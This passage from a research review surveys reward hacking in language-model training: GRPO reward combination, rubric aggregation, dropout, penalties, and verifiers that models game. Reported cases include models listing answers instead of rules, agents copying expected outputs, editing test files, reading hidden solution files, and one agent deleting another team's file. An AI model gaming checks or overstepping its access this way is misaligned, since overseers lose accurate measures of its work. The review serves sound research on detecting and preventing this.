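| D | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.41 | 0.51 |

The standard deviation is 0.05 for accuracy and about 0.33 for readability. GRPO therefore ranks D, the most readable translation, first, although B is more accurate and fairly readable. GRPO's advantages have a correlation of 0.99 with readability and −0.16 with accuracy, so training on this group would slightly favour less accurate translations. Under MO-GRPO, the correlation is 0.59 with each criterion, and B ranks first.

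Ichihara and colleagues found an extreme case of this when they trained Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into readable Japanese. With GRPO, the readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while the accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters, writing simple English instead. GPT-4o-mini rated the GRPO model's translations better than the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% for MO-GRPO.

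Two other models translated at least slightly better after ordinary GRPO than before it, so a dominant reward doesn't always make translations worse. Both improved more with MO-GRPO. But MO-GRPO gives every reward about the same influence, which is only right if designers care about them equally.

### An easy reward next to a hard one

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when one reward is much easier to earn than another. It defines multi-reward hacking as a case where the policy with the highest combined reward earns less true reward than some policy with a lower combined reward. This can happen even if each reward measures something people want, because the problem comes from how the rewards combine.

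Suppose a model can either work through a mathematics problem carefully or guess. Careful work gives a correct answer 91% of the time and a short answer 10% of the time. A guess is always short and is correct 10% of the time. If the reward gives 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for a short one, guessing earns more on average (1.10 points) than careful work (1.01 points).

Li and colleagues proved that, in a simplified version of GRPO with these two options, the policy ends up guessing almost every time, even if it starts by working carefully. The result holds for any rule that treats the two rewards interchangeably and gives credit for earning either one alone, as long as short answers are easier to produce.

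They tested this on real models by adding a second reward to a fixed check for correct answers. One experiment also rewarded answers under 200 tokens (fragments of text about the size of a short word). Another also rewarded negative final answers, although the correct answer was negative in only about 5% of the problems. The table shows how many problems Qwen3-4B solved in at least one of four attempts.

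| How the rewards combined | Solved, with brevity reward | Average tokens | Solved, with negative-answer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 63.4% |
| Plain sum | 22.0% | 9 | 4.1% |
| 90% correctness, 10% second reward | 21.3% | 9 | 61.6% |
| Lower of the two | 21.9% | 9 | 5.1% |
| MO-GRPO | 21.7% | 9 | 2.1% |
| Second reward counts only if correct | 58.1% | 175 | 63.2% |

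With the plain sum and a reward for brevity, the model gave an answer of about nine tokens with no working. With the negative-answer reward, nearly all its answers were negative. Something similar happened in programming when the researchers rewarded programs for finishing within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could do. The smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, learned to write programs that exited immediately. It solved none of the problems, compared with 32.5% when trained on correctness alone.

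Giving the second reward a small weight is unreliable, partly because GRPO rescales rewards within each group of answers. On a hard problem, all four answers in a group may be wrong. If one is short and brevity is worth 0.1, the rewards are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the short answer an advantage of 1.73, the same as if brevity were worth 1. A weight of 10% protected Qwen3-4B from the negative-answer reward, but the smaller model still collapsed.

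Taking the lower of the two rewards, as Amodei and colleagues suggested, also failed. This method rewards only answers that are both correct and short, so a long correct solution gets no reward, and the model ended up making guesses that were occasionally right.

These experiments are the clearest evidence so far that adding a term to a reward can cause hacking, since the model, problems and amount of training were the same with and without the second reward. But Li and colleagues chose rewards that were easy to exploit. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on an equally weighted sum of accuracy and format rewards without a similar collapse, probably because a model can use the right format and still solve the problem properly.

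### Changing how the criteria combine

The last row of Li and colleagues' results comes from a method that uses one reward as a gate. If P is the main reward and A the second one, both either 0 or 1, the combined reward is

R = P × (1 + λA) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0, a long correct answer 0.5 and a short correct answer 1, so the model can no longer gain from brevity alone. Compared with training on correctness alone, the gate made Qwen3-4B's answers 44% shorter but lowered the share of problems it solved by about 5 percentage points.

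To choose which reward is the gate, Li and colleagues suggest training briefly on each reward separately and picking the one that changes the model least. They reason that an easily exploited reward tends to push the model into strange new behaviour. This method picked correctness every time in their tests, but they acknowledge that a reward that changes the model little may not match what people want.

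*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead sorts the criteria into two to five groups. An answer gets a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in that group. In the chest pain example, the designers might put the ambulance criterion and two of the easy ones in a group with a weight of 6, and the other four easy criteria in a second group. The table compares this method with the plain sum and with using the ambulance criterion as a gate.

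| Answer | Weighted sum | Two groups | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six easy criteria, no ambulance | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Ambulance and one easy criterion from its group | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ambulance and both easy criteria from its group | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Grouping lowers the maximum reward for an answer that doesn't mention the ambulance, but it gives no reward to the second answer, which gets the most important thing right. The gate ranks all three answers sensibly, but it works only when one criterion clearly matters most. A model would also get no reward until it started recommending an ambulance.

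In the medical experiment, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared several ways of combining the same criteria:

| Training reward | Appropriateness |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with answers about 42% shorter | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, with different weights | 25.3 |
| Groups, with the criteria word for word | 34.9 |
| One score from a judge that reads the whole list | 36.7 |
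| Groups, rewritten and with added conditions for failure | 36.8 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss. Shorter answers and different weights recovered almost none of it. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model restored appropriateness, but only by preventing the model from learning much.

A single score for the whole list worked about as well as the full grouping method, so requiring all the criteria in a group to hold may not matter much. In both methods, no criterion earns points by itself.

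Grouped criteria may be harder to judge, since Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges often accept an answer that meets only part of a criterion. In science, where the criteria called for detailed derivations, grouping them without changing their wording improved results by at most 3.2 points, while rewriting each group as a single description improved them by 7.5 points.

The weighted sum isn't always harmful. In creative writing, it raised appropriateness by 16 points, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives no firm explanation for the increase.

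### Leaving out criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept the weighted sum but ignored a random selection of the criteria at each training step. A policy that opens every answer with a tidy summary to satisfy a criterion about organisation therefore earns points for the summary only some of the time.

When Qwen3-8B was trained on all the criteria, its score from a stronger judge on new medical questions peaked at 31.2% and then declined, while its score from the training judge kept rising to 72%. Leaving out about half the criteria, called dropout, raised the average score from the stronger judge late in training by 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. The largest gain in medicine was 3 points, for a smaller model. Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, Qwen3-8B lost 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 without.

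Dropping each criterion at random with probability f shrinks every criterion's expected contribution by the same factor, 1 − f, and GRPO's normalisation cancels that out. The reward therefore favours the same answers on average, so the method must work by adding noise. Yang and colleagues suggest that the noise mainly affects answers that score well because of one criterion, since an answer that is better in many ways scores well whichever criteria remain. They treat this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

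Rubrics often state the same requirement twice. If two criteria both reward a tidy summary and each is independently dropped with a 50% chance, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results when they dropped similar criteria together.

Leaving out 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than leaving out none, perhaps because the rest covered too little of what makes a good answer. Dropout also failed in a harder test, where Li and colleagues applied it to the sum of three rewards, for correctness, brevity and negative answers. The policy still exploited the two easy ones.

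### Revising criteria and adding penalties

Other researchers change the reward's criteria during training. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, first tested how much judges rely on what an answer contains. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted everything that met it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so 69.8% of the time.

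Their method therefore has the judge score each criterion on three things: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score is used. After each stage of training, the method gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy fails most often and rewrites criteria that are too vague, so "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location".

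The new method raised accuracy on a set of medical research questions by between 6.0 and 20.4 percentage points over ordinary GRPO for three models. Some of that gain may have little to do with hacking. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 70.0% with GRPO, 76.8% with the new method, and 76.6% with a different training algorithm without the revisions. Fan and Yoon ran each configuration only once.

The revisions made the rubrics longer. In one set of medical conversations, the average criterion grew from 40.8 to 46.3 words. Training from the beginning on the final rubric gave only about 5% of the improvement on one medical benchmark, which suggests that adjusting the rubric during training was more useful than the final wording.

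A related method adds penalties to a learned reward model. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, had a language model look at a sample of answers every five training steps. When it noticed a bad habit that the reward model seemed to favour, it wrote a penalty for that habit. The reward was then

reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

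Without penalties, the share of mental health counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In creative writing, almost every story came to include the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. These habits are a problem only when they appear in most answers, and a reward model that scores one answer at a time can't detect that.

| Task | Reward model alone, best point | Reward model alone, late in training | With penalties, late in training |
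|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.84 |
| Creative writing | 58.9 | 56.0 | 60.8 |

The scores come from separate benchmarks. The policies with penalties finished with higher scores than the others reached at any point, so stopping training early wouldn't have achieved the same result. On the counselling benchmark, the language model that wrote the penalties was also the main judge, which could have biased the comparison, but another judge found a similar difference.

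The method found 20 penalties in the counselling task, though they weren't all active at once, so the reward that was hacked less was the more complicated one. Baldo and colleagues also tried to teach the reward model about the same bad habits by retraining it on about 15,000 extra pairs of answers that showed them. The policy trained with this reward model still hacked it, mostly in different ways.

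In a smaller study, *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025) trained models to answer multiple-choice medical questions and applied two fixed penalties, one for stating the answer without any reasoning and one for writing a long text outside the space meant for reasoning.

| Model and test questions | Hacking rate without penalties | With penalties |
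|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, same kind as in training | 23% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, different kind | 45% | 20% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, same kind as in training | 11% | 6% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, different kind | 32% | 36% |

This evidence is weaker because the researchers used only 200 questions of each kind and counted hacks with essentially the same rules they used for the penalties. A model that found another way to avoid reasoning would have looked as if it had stopped hacking.

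*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* warns that every added shaping term gives a policy something new to exploit. This applies to penalties too, because GRPO compares each answer with the group's average, so a reward of 1 for short answers has the same effect as a penalty of 1 for long ones. Li and colleagues' models would have collapsed under either. The penalties in the counselling task probably worked because a model can stop saying "Okay" without giving a worse reply, but it can't easily solve a difficult mathematics problem in nine tokens.

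### Number, aggregation or gaps

The number of criteria doesn't seem to be the main problem. Li and colleagues' models collapsed with only two rewards and mostly recovered when the same two were combined differently. Baldo and colleagues reduced hacking by adding terms. Most of the successful fixes keep all the criteria, and some add more.

The way the criteria are combined has a large effect, at least in medicine. Appropriateness was 36.7 with a single score for the whole list and 26.0 with the weighted sum. Both rewards cover the same criteria in the same words, but the single score has one term instead of many, so this comparison is some of the best evidence for the claim about simple rewards in its most defensible form. However, the single score is simpler only in its arithmetic. The judge still has to weigh all the criteria against each other, and nobody can see directly how it does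 so.

Better aggregation still left the model's appropriateness score well below its original 54.1. Even with the full grouping method, answers were more than three times as long as the original model's, because adding relevant material still earned points and few criteria discouraged it. This part of the problem comes from an incomplete rubric, and fixing it takes more criteria or penalties. The judge's mistakes also contribute, and neither a better formula nor a more complete rubric would necessarily prevent them.

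A long rubric gives a model more easy ways to earn points than a short one when each criterion awards points separately. Designers could remove criteria that duplicate others or that a model can meet just by mentioning a word. Shortening the rubric further would probably help less than changing how it combines the scores, and it could easily remove the one criterion that stops a model from giving bad advice.

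## How simple pass-or-fail rewards are hacked

A pass-or-fail reward avoids the problems of long rubrics because it has only one criterion. Many developers use such rewards for mathematics and code, partly because models hacked learned reward models. But a pass-or-fail reward doesn't depend on how the model got its result, so training reinforces an answer that merely satisfies the check as much as one that solves the problem.

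Suppose a model solves a hard problem honestly in 5% of its honest attempts, but passes 20% of the time when it uses a shortcut. If it tries each approach equally often, four out of five rewarded attempts use the shortcut, so training mostly strengthens it.

### Lists instead of rules

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found a clear case of this in logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, and labels each train as eastbound or westbound. The model must write a general rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The original check applies the rule to the same trains and passes it if it labels them all correctly.

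Some models just listed the answers instead of looking for a rule: train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound, and so on. The list labels every train correctly, so it passes, but it would be useless for a new train. Other answers were written as rules but named particular cars, which amounts to the same list.

The researchers detected these shortcuts by renaming every train and car, leaving features such as colour unchanged, and checking the same answer again. An answer like "It has a red car" still passes after the renaming, but "Train 0 is eastbound" fails because no train has that name any more. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the original check but failed this stricter one.

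The table gives results for some of the models. The last column adds general rules and shortcuts together, since both pass the original check.

| Model | Shortcuts in all 1,000 puzzles | Hardest 250: general rule | Hardest 250: shortcut | Hardest 250: passed original check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 83 | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 3% | 74% | 77% |
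| Olmo-3.1 32B | 13 | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| Olmo-3 32B | 0 | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1% | 0% | 1% |

On the hardest puzzles, the original check would rank GPT-5 nano well above GPT-5, although nano found a general rule only 3% of the time. More reasoning also led to more shortcuts. GPT-5 mini took none at low effort, 32 at medium and 83 at high.

Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained on verifiable rewards, because the eight models they class as trained without such rewards took none. Two facts make this comparison weaker than it looks. OpenAI's training methods aren't public, so the researchers had to presume which group each of its models belonged in, and two Olmo-3 models trained on verifiable rewards also took no shortcuts. Olmo-3.1, which had more of the same training, took 13. This fits the idea that models discover shortcuts if trained long enough,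 but 13 in 1,000 is a low rate.

A training experiment gives better evidence. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3 model on the puzzles for about 500 steps, rewarding one with the original check and the other with the stricter check. In the run with the original check, the scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the score on the original check kept rising while the score on the stricter one levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of a maximum of 10. In the run with the stricter check, the gap stayed near zero.

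The experiment used one small model on one kind of puzzle, but only the check differed between the runs, so the original check very probably caused the shortcuts. The two rewards are about equally simple, since each comes from a fixed program that tests whether an answer labels trains correctly. The designers also wanted answers that don't depend on the trains' names, and only the stricter program tests for this.

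### Right answers without a derivation

A check on the final answer to a science problem has a similar gap, because a model can find the answer without working it out. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had to identify a thallium salt from data that included its metal content. The model recalled thallium sulphate from memory and confirmed that the metal content was about right, but never calculated the metal content of the other possible salts. Its answer was correct, so it would get full marks.

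The researchers asked specialists in mathematics, physics and chemistry to label 300 solutions, then used a panel of language models to judge several thousand more. The panel flagged shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. Part of this rise occurs because only strong models attempted the easy problems. For the strongest current model in each family, the rates were 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%.

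The share of correct answers reached by a shortcut ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1. Ren and colleagues consider their rates lower bounds because the panel missed 40 shortcuts that the experts had found and raised only 32 false alarms. Those numbers are close, though, and false alarms could outnumber misses in a set of solutions with fewer shortcuts.

Some of the cases are also debatable. In one, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given product. It estimated their size from the sixth root of the product, tested numbers nearby, and multiplied candidates together until the result matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the problem was supposed to test number theory. But a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so the multiplication proves that the answer is right. The method is a hack only if the designers wanted practice in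 number theory rather than just the six primes, and the reward is the same in both cases.

The form of the answer seems to matter too. The panel flagged 16% of solutions on PHYBench, a difficult physics benchmark, and 42% on the mathematics part of Humanity's Last Exam. Ren and colleagues suggest that a whole number or the name of a compound is easier to guess and check than a formula, though they haven't tested this directly. If so, the answers that are easiest for a program to check may also be the easiest for a model to find by searching.

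Training on final answers could plausibly teach models to guess. A model that gives up on a problem earns nothing, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average. Ren and colleagues propose this explanation as a conjecture, "without claiming causality", and ran no training experiment to test it. It doesn't fit well with their result for GPT-4.1, an older model that had the highest rate of all even though OpenAI didn't train it to reason at length. But GPT-4.1 was also the least accurate model in the comparison, so it may have had more occasions to guess.

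Telling models not to take shortcuts reduced the rate of shortcuts, from 22.3% to 6.9% with the strictest instructions. Reported accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, mostly because the models declined to answer 22.5% of the problems. The share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the lost accuracy had therefore come from shortcuts, but the instructions also stopped the models from solving a few problems they otherwise could have.

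### Agents that can see the tests

Coding agents can often read the tests used to grade their work. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested three commercial agents on 154 hard programming problems, each in a folder with some of its tests and the script that runs them. An agent could hack the tests by copying the expected outputs into its program or by editing the test files.

Nine of the problems had faulty tests, which rejected some correct answers or contradicted the instructions. Hacking was far more common on those nine.

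| Agent | Hacked, 145 clear problems | Hacked, 9 faulty problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 0.7% | 44% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.1% | 33% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.7% | 22% |

With nine problems, 44% is only four cases, so the ranking of the agents in the last column means little, but the difference between the columns is much too large to be chance. That difference also qualifies the idea that a check does little harm by rejecting correct answers. A wrong rejection only wastes effort if the agent can't see the expected output, but when the output is visible, copying it may be the only way to pass.

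Claude Code also wrote a partial solution to 21% of the clear problems, such as a program that worked properly for small inputs but returned a fixed value for large ones. Gabor and colleagues don't count these as outright hacks, since they may be the best the agent could do. A pass-or-fail reward would still give them full credit if the tests missed the cases where they fail.

Developers can keep some tests hidden to catch programs written for the visible ones. Gabor and colleagues hid up to ten tests per problem, and on the clear problems no program with copied answers passed them all. But three of Claude Code's partial solutions passed every test, including the hidden ones, because the tests didn't cover enough of the possible inputs. A language model that read the code spotted hacks better than the hidden tests did. On the clear problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and, as far as the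 researchers could tell, missed no hacks. They caution that short competition programs are probably easier to judge than large software projects.

None of the agents was learning from the tests in this experiment. Their behaviour came from earlier training on rewards that the developers haven't fully described, so the experiment shows how agents respond to a simple score but not what training on that score would teach them.

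### Harder tasks, more hacking

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* found 40 shortcuts in the easier half of its puzzles and 458 in the harder half. On the easiest 250, GPT-5 nano found a general rule 99% of the time and took no shortcuts. The rule is more difficult to find in harder puzzles, but listing the answers takes no more thought and passes just as reliably.

The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* offers a similar explanation for agents that use software tools. A separate program marks each result as right or wrong. All 13 models exploited shortcuts at least as often on the hard versions of the tasks as on the standard ones. A typical honest solution took 12 actions on a standard task and 23 on a hard one. The rate of exploits for OpenAI's o3 rose from 11.8% on standard tasks to 19.6% on hard ones. In one standard task, the honest method took about eight actions, while o3 took two to find the answers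 in a leftover file and copy them.

Agents may also hack more when they are unsure whether their work is correct. When the testers chained tasks together, the hacking rate jumped at the fifth task, the first that the program marked on data the agent couldn't see. On the earlier tasks, an agent could check its own work before moving on.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, where an agent either wins a game or doesn't, most models also hacked more as the games got harder. The researchers raised the difficulty by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, shuffling a sliding puzzle more, or adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi. They left the same two loopholes in place at every difficulty, a hidden file with the solution and a bug in the game's code. They ran only ten games for each combination of model, game and difficulty, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

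In all these experiments, hacking increased while the scoring rule stayed the same, so a low hacking rate on an old benchmark is hard to interpret. Gabor and colleagues found that newer Anthropic reasoning models hacked less than older ones on the same problems, but they point out that the hacking may have moved to harder tasks.

A harder task gives a model more reason to take a shortcut but doesn't force it to. GPT-5 failed to find a general rule for half of the 250 hardest train puzzles but took a shortcut on only one. GPT-4o failed on almost all of them and took no shortcuts.

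### The same tests, different models

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, compares how often 20 AI models cheat in the same 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the launch.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
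|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The estimates are imprecise. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also cheated in 4.1% of runs, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Small differences near the top of the table could therefore be chance, but the difference between the top and the bottom is too large for that. Gray Swan also counts behavior that doesn't involve fooling a scorer. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was using.

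The models cheated at different rates in the same scenarios, so something besides the scoring must affect how often a model cheats. The tracker doesn't show what that is. The models' developers may have trained them on different rewards, so reward design could still matter a great deal during training.

A comparison in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* is slightly more informative, because DeepSeek published the reward for one of the models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with one of the simplest rewards any developer has described, based only on accuracy and format, and it had the highest reward hacking rate of the 13 models, at 13.9%. DeepSeek-V3 has the same architecture and original training data but learned mainly from examples afterwards, and its rate was 0.6%. The rest of their later training also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward, and there was no third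 version trained with a more complicated reward.

How often a model hacks also depends on the kind of loophole. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solution file but exploited bugs in the games in 28% of runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited the bugs in 8% of runs but read its opponent's private instructions in 34% of runs of two-player games. A model's low average may partly reflect which loopholes the testers chose.

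The same model can cheat at very different rates under the same check. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with more than 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' work. When agents started a new problem with no earlier work to look at, 32% cheated. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 70% did. After an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated.

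### Simple scores and complicated machinery

Someone who favours simple rewards could reply that many of these rewards only look simple, because a coding agent's score depends on test files and other code that the agent can often access. If agents exploit that code, the cases are evidence against complicated scoring systems rather than simple scores.

The reply works well for the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*. The most common exploits there were faking the results of earlier steps (31%) and finding answers in files that the agent wasn't supposed to use (24%). NIST, the US standards agency, calls the second problem "solution contamination". The testers then hardened the environment by verifying each step, protecting the files involved in marking, and restricting what agents could read. The share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed correctly barely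 changed (83.2% to 82.8%).

The tasks and the pass-or-fail marking stayed the same, so most of the hacking must have come from the setup around them. The testers reduced it by adding restrictions and protections rather than by simplifying that setup. Restricting file access gave agents less to exploit and on its own cut hacking by 37%. The most effective single measure cut it by 42% by adding stricter rules about the format of results and more protection around the marking.

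*Hack-Verifiable Environments* can't settle the question because it plants every loophole in the files or code around the games. This design can measure how readily a model exploits such loopholes, but it can't reveal flaws in a correctly computed score.

The reply fails on the train puzzles, which are a better test of it. The models gave a single written answer and had no access to the program that checked it. That program worked as intended, passing the lists because they labelled all the trains correctly. A shorter or more secure program for the same check would have passed them too. Likewise, a shorter or more secure version of the sorting check would have passed the evolved program that returned an empty list.

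The puzzle reward was short and a program computed it correctly, but it was still unsafe because of what the check left out. This is consistent with the narrower claim that the simpler of two rewards with the same coverage is safer.

A model could still pass the stricter check with a list that describes each eastbound train by features that no westbound train has, such as "a red car and a short roof, or a long blue car with three wheels". The list would pass because renaming the trains doesn't change their features. Designers could catch most such lists by testing the answer on trains that the model hasn't seen. This would again add to the check, but the reward would still be a single pass or fail.
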